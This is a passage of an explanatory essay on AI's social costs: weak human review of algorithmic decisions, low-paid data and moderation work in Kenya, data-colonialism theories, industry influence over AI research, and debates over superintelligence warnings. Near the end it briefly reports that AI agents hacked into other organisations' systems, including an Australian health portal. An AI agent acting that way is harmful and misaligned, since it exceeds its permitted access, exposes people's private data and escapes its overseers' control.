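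The Act also has the weakness that Green found. A developer can warn overseers about automation bias, but the doctors in Pakistan had far more preparation than that and still followed bad advice.

### What real oversight would need

An overseer needs enough time to look at the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system covered routine claims and sped up payment, but nobody can review even a routine medical claim in 1.2 seconds.

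An overseer also needs information that did not come from the software, as the hotline workers in Allegheny had. When Detroit settled with Williams in 2024, it agreed that police would no longer arrest people solely because of a facial recognition match. Having the overseer record a preliminary decision before she sees the recommendation is also promising. In experiments this reduced overreliance, though it takes up some of the time that automation was supposed to save.

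The authority to overrule an algorithm is of little use if using it is risky. From 2014, Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Job centre staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, partly because they lacked time and feared their supervisors. In the United States, the news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted, and that staff who did not could be disciplined. UnitedHealth said the tool was only a guide.

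These examples make the conditions plausible, but they do not show how much each one matters. An agency could measure this by randomly giving some caseworkers fewer cases, or a guarantee that overrides would not count against them. It could also add cases with known errors, as airports test baggage screeners with fake weapons, and publish how many the caseworkers caught.

Even a careful reviewer cannot catch some faults when checking individual cases. A debt that Robodebt had miscalculated, for example, could look plausible in a single file. Green therefore proposes "institutional oversight", under which an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing, provide evidence that any human review would work, and get public approval before adopting it. This would expose a system like Michigan's if someone independent checked the evidence. It would help less against a government that wanted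 the system to be harsh and had a majority willing to approve it.

Required oversight also differs from the influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear will be lost. Officials had that influence because agencies needed their work. If software can do the work, a reviewer is there only because the law requires it, and the government can change the law. If the software is usually right, the agency will also be tempted to remove the reviewer, who costs money and causes delays.

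## Who works and who gains in the global AI supply chain

People check the examples an AI system learns from long before a caseworker or doctor reviews its answers. Many of these workers are in Kenya, India or Venezuela and earn a few dollars an hour. They rarely know what the system is for and have no say in how anyone uses it. Scholars of the AI supply chain study them alongside the miners, writers and chip makers who contribute to an AI product, and ask who gets the money.

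### Where a chatbot's money goes

A subscription to ChatGPT costs $20 a month. The service runs on servers that need capacitors containing tantalum, a metal that comes largely from central Africa. At Rubaya, in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, men dig the ore by hand for a few dollars a day. The rebel group M23 captured the area in 2024, and UN experts estimated that it collected about $800,000 a month by taxing the trade. AI companies use only a small part of the world's tantalum, so they share responsibility for what happens at Rubaya with the makers of phones and cars.

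The chip designer earns far more. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. At six cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run it at full power for a year would cost roughly $0.5 billion, so electricity companies receive much less than Nvidia even over the several years that the chips last. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

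ChatGPT also learned from text that millions of people wrote, most of whom were not paid for it. Some publishers have negotiated payments, and Reddit sells AI companies access to its forums. Google's deal with Reddit was reportedly worth about $60 million a year, none of which went to the people who wrote the posts.

OpenAI needed a filter to stop its model from repeating the worst material in its training data, and building the filter required labelled examples. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023 that workers in Nairobi had read and labelled descriptions of murder, torture and child abuse to provide them. The workers were employed by Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama replied that its fee also covered managers and offices, and that workers could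 earn up to $3.74 an hour.

The contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, or roughly 16,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Paying the workers $20 an hour instead of $2 would have cost about $288,000 more. In October 2025, OpenAI's current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of their shares. OpenAI could easily have afforded better pay in Nairobi, but it didn't need to offer it because many educated people there were looking for work.

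At the other end of the chain, Microsoft received $4 of each $20 OpenAI subscription as its share of revenue. Much of the rest pays for computing. OpenAI has lost money for most of its existence, so its investors have in effect subsidised its users, including those in Kenya.

### Which countries host the computers

Researchers at the University of Oxford found data centres suited to advanced AI in only 32 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which also uses the Oxford data, counts 33 countries, 24 of which had the chips to train advanced models as well as run them. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* notes that more than 150 countries had no such data centres.

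These figures come from the locations that large cloud companies advertise, so they leave out private and government supercomputers. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* notes that this method shows which types of chip are available in a place but not how many, so a country with one modest cluster counts as much as the United States. By volume, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10% to China and the remaining 18% to all other countries, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

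The number of host countries has probably risen since the Oxford count. Governments and their partners announced more AI infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, but more than 80% of the investment is in the Middle East and East Asia. In February, South Africa was still the only African country with a cloud region from any provider that S&P Global (2026) tracks, though Oracle planned to open regions in Kenya and Morocco.

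A programmer in Nairobi can rent chips in Frankfurt, so distance alone does not stop her from using AI. Location matters more to her government, which can inspect or regulate machines in Kenya but not in Germany. Even in Kenya, a foreign company may run the machines. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines 775 data centres outside the United States and concludes that building them locally does not guarantee control. In the Oxford data, American companies operate 87 of the main hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

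Across the AI industry, a country can do much of the work while a company elsewhere owns the business. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and records which ones each country's firms supply and which its territory hosts. Swiss firms supply nine, only one of which involves production in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms supply one, but Vietnam hosts four, including chip packaging and testing.

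### Theories of a colonial economy

Nick Couldry of the London School of Economics and Ulises Mejias of the State University of New York at Oswego think this distribution of work and profit has a long history. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), they argue that companies are appropriating human life by turning people's friendships, journeys, sleep and work into a continuous source of data from which others profit. This requires what they call data relations, arrangements that make people produce data as they go about their day. Examples include a driver having to use an app to get work and a pupil having to use their school's online learning platform.

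Couldry and Mejias also describe how companies make data look free. European colonisers often treated inhabited land as if it belonged to nobody. Similarly, technology executives have called data "exhaust" or "the new oil", as though it had been lying around until they collected it. Consent can also be meaningless. From 1513, Spanish conquerors read out the *Requerimiento*, a demand to submit to the Crown and the Church or face war, to people who did not understand Spanish. Couldry and Mejias compare it to the terms of service that people accept without reading.

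Julie Cohen made a similar point about "raw" data without calling it colonial. Couldry and Mejias use the word because empires seized land, silver and labour well before the first factories, and this wealth helped industrial capitalism to develop. They expect the appropriation of data to help another economic order develop, though nobody can yet see its form. In their theory, companies take data from Londoners as well as Kenyans. This breadth makes the theory less useful for explaining why a professor in London is so much better off than a miner in Rubaya.

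Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) is better on such differences because it follows the materials and the labour. In 2018, Crawford and the artist Vladan Joler mapped the life of an Amazon Echo speaker from mining to disposal. They calculated that a child mining cobalt in Congo for a dollar a day would need more than 700,000 years to earn what Jeff Bezos gained in one day. Bezos's gain was mostly a rise in Amazon's share price, so the comparison does not show how much of Amazon's profit came from Congolese mines. Crawford's work is more useful for identifying who is involved in the supply chain than for working out what they owe one another.

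Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin, worries more about who defines the problems AI is supposed to solve. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), she discusses Facebook's project to map Africa's population from satellite images. Facebook presented the project as humanitarian, but she objects that it also makes a private company an authority on where Africans live. She also criticises lending apps that judge people by data from their phones, and African entrepreneurs who talk about "mining" their compatriots for data. Timnit Gebru makes a related complaint about language models in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026). She says the internet text they learn from represents dominant views, and that Wikipedia is "overwhelmingly Western and male".

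Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac wrote *Decolonial AI* (2020) partly for engineers. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The paper distinguishes colonialism, the rule of one people by another, from "coloniality", the patterns of power that outlast it. One of its examples of coloniality is testing risky technology on people with little legal protection, as when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica worked on elections in Nigeria and Kenya. The paper recommends that developers learn from the communities their systems affect instead of arriving with a finished product. Large companies can adopt this advice without giving up any control, which makes it practical but limits how much it would change.

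Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) applies the comparison to OpenAI. Hao, a journalist, interviewed about 260 people, more than 90 of whom had worked there. She argues that AI companies resemble empires because they claim resources that are not theirs, exploit labour, control the production of knowledge and justify it all with a civilising mission. Much of the support for this argument comes from her reporting in Kenya, Venezuela and Chile. But the blogger Andy Masley found that the book overstated, by a factor of about a thousand, how much water a planned Google data centre in Chile might use relative to local residents. Hao acknowledged the error, which came from a mistaken unit. It weakens the book's claims about water but does not affect her interviews with data workers.

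### How researchers study data work

Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, an anthropologist and a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, gave this labour its best-known name in *Ghost Work* (2019). They interviewed more than 200 people in the United States and India, surveyed thousands more and analysed data from four online platforms, including one that Microsoft ran for its own use. Workers spent unpaid hours searching for tasks and could lose their accounts, and the money in them, without explanation. They helped one another find good jobs and avoid bad clients, although the platforms treated them as isolated individuals. Some workers liked choosing their own hours.

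In 2018, Kotaro Hara and colleagues measured the pay more precisely, using a browser plug-in that recorded 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Once they counted unpaid time, the median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. People who install such a plug-in may not be typical, but the records are more reliable than workers' memories.

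Gray and Suri expected this work to continue, because each task that machines learn reveals another that they cannot yet do. They were right that demand would continue, but perhaps wrong about who would do the work. As AI systems learned to label ordinary images and text, developers began to hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to produce harder examples. Mercor, an American company that recruits them, said in 2025 that its experts earned more than $85 an hour on average. This benefits the experts but does little for people who used to do simpler labeling, such as drawing boxes around pedestrians in images.

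*Feeding the Machine* (2024), by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, draws on more than a decade of fieldwork to describe the wider supply chain. It follows seven people, including an investor, a technician in an Icelandic data centre and a Ugandan annotator whom the book calls Anita. Anita earns just over a dollar an hour watching footage of drivers for signs of tiredness, which helps train a vehicle safety system. The seven accounts show how little people at one end of the chain know about those at the other, but they are too few to show how common such conditions are.

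The Data Workers' Inquiry, led by Milagros Miceli, pays data workers to investigate their own workplaces. It began publishing in 2024 with 15 workers in countries such as Venezuela, Syria, Kenya and Germany, who chose the questions and produced essays, films and podcasts. The idea goes back to a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880. Colleagues tell these researchers things they might hide from a visiting professor, especially if they have signed confidentiality agreements. But workers who join such a project are likely to be unusually critical of their employers.

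*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) combines workers' accounts with a map of 17 outsourcing firms that operate in 43 African countries, mostly for North American and European clients. The research involved a union of African data workers, who objected to their working conditions but not to the work itself. Many other data workers have no office or local employer to complain to. Most data workers in poorer countries find tasks through international platforms such as Appen, according to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), which studies Egyptians who work this way.

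### Kenya's moderators in court

The best-documented case is Facebook's moderation centre in Nairobi, which Sama ran until March 2023. Its moderators removed violent and sexual posts from across Africa. In court papers, they say they earned about $2.20 an hour while people in Europe and the United States got $18 to $20 for similar work (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). Kenyan prices are roughly a third of American ones, so $2.20 buys about as much as $6.50 would in the United States, which is still far less than $18.

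Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist, examined 140 of the moderators about a year after they stopped work. Many still had symptoms of post-traumatic stress or severe depression, according to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* reports that at least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication. The moderators were suing, and some had fled wars before taking the job, so the figures cannot show how much of their suffering the job caused. But they watched such material for eight to ten hours a day, so the job very likely caused much of it. Meta and Sama say that mental health professionals were available to the moderators.

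Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022, alleging human trafficking and union busting. In January 2023, Meta decided to close the centre, and more than 200 people lost their jobs. About 185 moderators then brought a second case. They say Meta told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes in *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions* that some were migrants who might have had to leave Kenya and so lose access to its courts. The moderators are seeking $1.6 billion, according to Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*.

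Meta argued that it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. Litigation over this argument took years, as Nothias describes in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. One judge provisionally held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they used its software. Mediation failed in 2023, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal let both cases continue, so the moderators have won the right to sue Meta in Kenya. The labour court then postponed rulings due on 12 February 2026, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026) reports that campaigners were still calling for compensation in November 2026.

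Sama meanwhile kept labelling data for Meta, including recordings from its Ray-Ban smart glasses. It announced 1,108 layoffs in April 2026 after losing that contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In August, Muthoni reported a new suit by 30 former workers, who want 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million). One says he was shown only sexual clips, and that the company made him sign a confidentiality agreement when he protested.

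### Whether "colonialism" is the right word

Many people accept most of this evidence but dislike the comparison with colonialism. One difference is that a company can copy data without taking it away, whereas a farmer who loses land cannot farm it. Couldry and Mejias answer that people lose the freedom to live without someone recording and using what they do. The case of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, suggests a more concrete reply. Te Hiku gathered recordings from its community to build its own speech recognition software. OpenAI then released Whisper, a free system trained on more than 1,300 hours of Māori audio. Nobody lost a recording, but Te Hiku feared that outsiders would profit from the language and decide how machines used it. Still, a community can recover from this kind of loss more easily than from losing its land.

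The comparison may also trivialise colonial violence. King Leopold II's rule in Congo from 1885 to 1908 probably killed millions of people, and accepting website cookies does nobody comparable harm. Eve Tuck and Wayne Yang argued in 2012 that "decolonisation" should mean returning Indigenous land, and that using the word for other good causes lets people avoid returning it. Couldry and Mejias say they are comparing the two systems' purpose, dispossession, rather than their violence. Their position is consistent, but much of the moral force of the word "colonialism" comes from the violence, so readers will tend to include it in the comparison anyway. Mohamed, Png and Isaac's "coloniality" is more defensible because it refers to inequalities that colonial rule helped create, such as Kenya's position as an English-speaking country with low wages.

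African governments and companies also make their own choices. Congo stopped exporting cobalt in February 2025 and later imposed quotas, and the price more than doubled. Gathimba (2026) writes in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs so much that it has effectively sided with Meta. Defenders of the theory reply that empires always relied on local rulers and merchants, and Birhane herself criticises African entrepreneurs. The point about empires is historically accurate, but if a government's resistance and its cooperation both count as signs of colonialism, it is hard to say what would count against the theory.

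Economists' main objection would be that people take these jobs because their alternatives are worse. At 45 hours a week, $2.20 an hour comes to about $430 a month, more than three times Nairobi's minimum wage for unskilled work. David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar of MIT and their colleague Kate Wahnschafft ran a randomised trial with applicants to Sama. Those who received training and a chance of a job there later had higher earnings and less unemployment than the control group. The trial is much better evidence of the jobs' benefits than interviews with satisfied or angry workers.

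However, the trial compares working at Sama with young people's other options in Nairobi, not with what Sama's clients could have paid. It measured employment and income, but a moderator who earns more than her neighbours can still develop post-traumatic stress. The 32-year-old who told the court about his first day said nobody had warned him what he would see. He watched militants murder five men and stayed because he did not want to lose a new job. Shutting down the industry would hurt people like him, which is presumably why the African data workers want better conditions instead.

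### Influence that many people never had

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies and states are fairly well aligned with people today because people vote, spend and work. Voting, spending and working gave Facebook's moderators in Nairobi little influence over Meta. They had no vote in the United States, where Meta is based. They hardly mattered as customers, since in the last quarter of 2023 Meta earned about $68 from each Facebook user in the United States and Canada but only about $5 from each user in the region that includes Africa. Meta needed moderators, but it could replace the ones in Nairobi by changing contractors.

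Facebook's users in Ethiopia had even less influence. Many relied on it for news during the war in Tigray, which local media barely covered. In 2021, a viral post identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, as Tigrayan and linked him to a rebel party. Three weeks after the first such post, gunmen killed him outside his home. His son sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms amplified such posts, and the case was due back in Kenya's High Court on 12 November 2026. Gathimba writes that Facebook had preferred milder measures to removing hateful posts because it wanted to protect its user engagement figures.

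Colonial history also casts doubt on the idea that needing people's work makes institutions serve them. Leopold's agents needed Congolese labour to collect rubber, and they got it by taking hostages and mutilating people. Leopold gave up the colony mainly because of a campaign in Europe and America. Kulveit and colleagues allow for such abuses, but the Congo suggests that people gain influence from their work only if they can safely refuse to do it, which is a stricter condition than theirs.

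The account of humans gradually losing influence therefore fits only some people, because many others never had influence over the systems that matter most. But people with little influence could still lose what they have. Congo can raise the price of cobalt only while buyers need it, and the union that Nairobi's moderators formed in 2023 would have little leverage if AI did their work. Kenyans who lost their jobs to AI would also find it harder to get compensation than Americans, who could at least vote for a government with the power to tax the company responsible.

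## How AI companies shape research and public debate

A few companies own most of the computers and data needed to study AI, so outside researchers often have to rely on indirect sources. For example, outsiders know what Nairobi's moderators earned mainly from court papers and journalists. The same companies employ many of the experts and fund some university research. Critics argue that this gives the companies influence over what people know about AI. Some also argue that the industry's warnings about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, are a form of marketing.

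### Grants and the tobacco comparison

In 1954, after scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette makers set up a committee to pay for research. The grants made them look responsible, and much of the money went to questions other than whether smoking kills. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, argue that technology companies use research funding in similar ways. In their account, the funding improves the companies' public image, lets them influence universities' events and decisions, affects which questions scientists ask, and helps the companies find academics who might be useful allies.

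The comparison with cigarette makers fits research on AI's harms best. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites an earlier finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company. Such companies also sponsor FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic harms, according to *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a paper presented at FAccT itself. But cigarette makers paid for research partly to create doubt about a danger they knew was real. Most corporate AI grants pay for making the technology work better, so the likelier harm is that some questions get little attention.

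Companies directly fund a small share of AI research. Gnewuch and Ruas examined nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, while public bodies and non-profits funded about half of the papers. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of the company-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. This might reflect the companies' influence, or they may be good at choosing whom to fund.

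### Salaries, computers and data

Grants matter less if the researchers already work for the companies. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured industry's role in AI research. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were getting "priced out".

| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs in North America | 21% (2004) | Almost 70% (2020) |
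| Papers at leading AI conferences, counting any with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| The largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Top results on 20 benchmarks, alone or with universities | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

By 2021, companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times bigger than universities'. That year, industry spent more than $340 billion on AI worldwide, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion.

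Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that companies produced 87 of the 95 models from 2025 that Epoch AI considers notable, and universities produced one on their own. However, the report also found that universities still wrote 68% of AI papers in 2024, and that companies contributed six of that year's 100 most-cited papers, down from 19 in 2022.

Companies have also become more secretive, so the fall does not necessarily mean that they have lost influence. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code. University researchers publish a great deal, but often about systems they could not build and cannot fully inspect.

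Companies also decide who can see their data. In 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the site, saying it was protecting users' privacy. Chatbot companies similarly control records of what people ask their products. Edlich and Slok's study of American jobs, for example, relied on data from Anthropic, which deserves credit for publishing such data but also chooses what to publish.

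In her 2021 essay "The Steep Cost of Capture", Meredith Whittaker concluded more broadly that the companies "make the water in which AI research swims", a line that Birhane and colleagues quote. She compared them to the US military, which dominated American science during the Cold War. Around 2012, researchers found that old algorithms worked much better with far more data and computing power, which the big companies already had. The field then adopted methods that suited those companies. The companies also supply the field's programming tools and pay salaries to some professors who publish under a university's name.

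Joel Klinger and colleagues found in 2020 that AI researchers in companies specialise in methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and do less work on AI's social effects and its uses in health. Researchers chose these methods because they worked, but that doesn't explain everything researchers neglect.

### Gebru's departure from Google

In 2020, when Google was already using language models in its search engine, Timnit Gebru, who still worked there, wrote the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with the linguist Emily Bender and others. "Stochastic parrot" was their term for a language model, which they said strings words together according to patterns in its training data without understanding them. They warned that ever larger models would use a lot of money and energy, absorb racist and sexist views from more text than anyone could check, and produce fluent writing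 that readers would mistake for the product of thought.

In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google did not meet her conditions, she would work out a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising Google's diversity efforts as pointless. In early December Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

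Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the team had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, replied that reviewers had always checked his papers for confidential material and never for the quality of the literature review. Reuters reported later that month that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" and had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light.

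Google had some basis for calling Gebru's departure a resignation, since she had raised the possibility of leaving. But she had offered to discuss a date, and Google ended her job at once. The Associated Press wrote in Fortune (2022) that Google "pushed her out", which seems fair. The Reuters report makes it more likely that Google objected to her conclusions as well as her timing.

The paper came out in March 2021 despite Google's efforts to suppress it, and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models. Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) honours Gebru for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence". But most researchers could not count on such support. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that her manager, Samy Bengio, had probably been protecting her team until then. In February 2021 Google also fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, saying she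 had moved confidential files out of the company. Employees who saw both women leave may have chosen safer topics, but there is no way to count how many papers went unwritten as a result.

### Superintelligence as a sales pitch

Companies also have an advantage in the press. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of *New York Times* coverage of AI, which found that 67% of quotes came from representatives of technology companies and 6% from civil society. The company representatives appeared as "experts" and the others as "sceptics".

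The AI Now Institute argues that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is especially useful to the industry, and calls it "the argument to end all arguments". If AGI will soon cure diseases and stop climate change, complaints about a data centre's electricity use seem petty. In 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than constrain the technology. AI Now's objection does not depend on AGI being impossible, since a town could reasonably ask who would pay for its new power lines even if Schmidt were right about what AI could do.

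Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the ambition to build AGI to seven overlapping movements, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL. They discuss these movements in a 2024 paper and at a live event published as Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* The movements include transhumanism, which aims to enhance people with technology, and longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, and that those who promise an AI utopia and those who fear extinction belong to the same tradition. They would prefer engineers to build systems with a specific purpose, because others can test whether such systems are safe.

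The movements do have links to the AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long feared that AI could cause human extinction, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first big funding round. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement, promised OpenAI $30 million in 2017. People who feared advanced AI therefore helped to pay for it, though others from the same circles want to stop it altogether. The link to eugenics cannot settle whether the movements' ideas are true, and it is much stronger for some movements than for others. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society, whereas effective altruists are best known for giving away malaria nets.

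Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who left Google to join Gebru's institute, wrote *The AI Con* (2025) for a general audience. They argue that "AI" is a marketing label for many unrelated technologies, and that companies use it to justify cutting jobs and offering worse services. In their view, "boosters" and "doomers" both exaggerate what the software can do, and ridicule is a good response to both. Language models have since proved more capable than the book suggests, but a technology can be both powerful and overhyped, as railways were for British investors in the 1840s.

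Gebru made the charge most directly in October 2026, two days after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other executives joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards. She said that such leaders market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying for "self-policing", so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws (Goodman 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). She returned to the subject in November on a podcast about whether the apocalyptic story is a scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power (Duran 2026, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*).

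These critics make three charges that people often treat as one. They say that executives may not believe their own warnings, that the warnings may help the companies whether or not anyone believes them, and that the warnings may distract people from the harm AI already does.

### Whether executives mean what they say

Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI was founded that December and had no product to sell for years, so he was not advertising one. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026) that there are reasons to be cynical about the chief executives, but that they sincerely fear losing control of AI. His institute wants to stop the companies from building superintelligence, so he has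 little reason to flatter them. But he shares their fear, which may make him quicker to believe they are sincere.

Former employees are better witnesses because they no longer benefit from the companies' marketing. Stan (2026), in *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'*, reports that former AI researchers gave New York City councillors such warnings in October. One of those involved, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later let him keep them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that such agreements restricted discussion of every kind of harm, including extinction. A company that wanted to spread fear of extinction would probably not have paid its staff to keep quiet about it.

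This evidence makes it unlikely that executives are generally insincere, but it does not show that all of them are frank. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to license the most powerful AI systems. *Time* reported the next month that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken its AI Act.

### Whether the warnings help the companies

An AI company can sincerely warn about the risks of AI and still benefit from any regulation that results. Suppose a licence costs $5 million a year in tests and paperwork. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $10 million. Large companies might therefore welcome rules that keep smaller rivals out.

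The main laws that safety advocates have promoted try to avoid this. California's SB 1047, which the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and could have faced lawsuits over catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic cautiously supported an amended version, and the governor vetoed it. A year later, California passed a weaker law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million.

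These costs are small for companies of this size, but the industry has spent heavily to avoid larger ones. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political committee with more than $100 million. In 2025 the committee chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. This campaign suggests that fear of AI does not reliably produce rules that suit the companies.

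Birhane and colleagues examined 100 news articles and found 249 examples of methods companies can use to influence regulation, from lobbying to ignoring the law. The articles also contained 11 recurring arguments for leaving the industry alone, none of them about extinction. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation. The evidence is limited because the articles stop in early 2025 and two people labelling the same article independently agreed exactly on only 21 of the 100. It still suggests that companies usually resist regulation with arguments much older than those about extinction.

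Gebru has a better case about the voluntary standards of 2026. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) describes investors and founders as delighted with the White House's approach. Signing a pledge does not protect a company from lawsuits, but it could give Congress an excuse not to pass a law. Her case still lacks evidence that warnings about superintelligence led to this result. An administration that disliked regulation might have preferred voluntary standards anyway.

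The warnings may also attract investors, since a product that could end the world sounds powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers the simpler explanation that hype and fear rose together because ChatGPT impressed people.

### Whether they distract from present harms

A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* replies that some critics want to push aside a danger that deserves serious discussion now. Neither position settles whether talking about one risk makes people care less about the other, a question researchers can test.

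*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years and how much they would matter.

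The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and in the first experiment they increased it by 0.18 points. In every group in the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

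One result does point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read headlines about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and by the usual standard about three of those would look significant by chance. After correction for this, the result was just short of significance. The third, larger experiment found no such drop.

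The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make readers forget about bias. They are weaker evidence about governments, because a participant can rate two risks highly, while a minister has to divide limited time and money between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about funding and regulators' attention.

The best example of distraction at this level is the international summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced AI, and more than 100 unions, campaign groups and individuals complained that the organisers had sidelined the people AI was already affecting. But the order President Biden signed that week covered discrimination and workers' rights as well as catastrophic risks, and the EU's AI Act also deals with both kinds of harm. Research on current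 harms doesn't simply compete with research on extinction for funding either, since the foundations that fund DAIR were never major supporters of extinction research.

Present and future harms are also getting harder to separate. Democracy Now! reports that companies' AI agents have recently hacked into other organisations' systems, including the portal of Australia's public health insurance programme. This is a privacy problem for Australians now, and the kind of loss of control that safety researchers predicted. Gradual disempowerment also starts from present concerns, such as jobs and public services. AI companies would find this risk awkward to use in their marketing, because products that work as intended could still cause it.

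### Who pays for safety research

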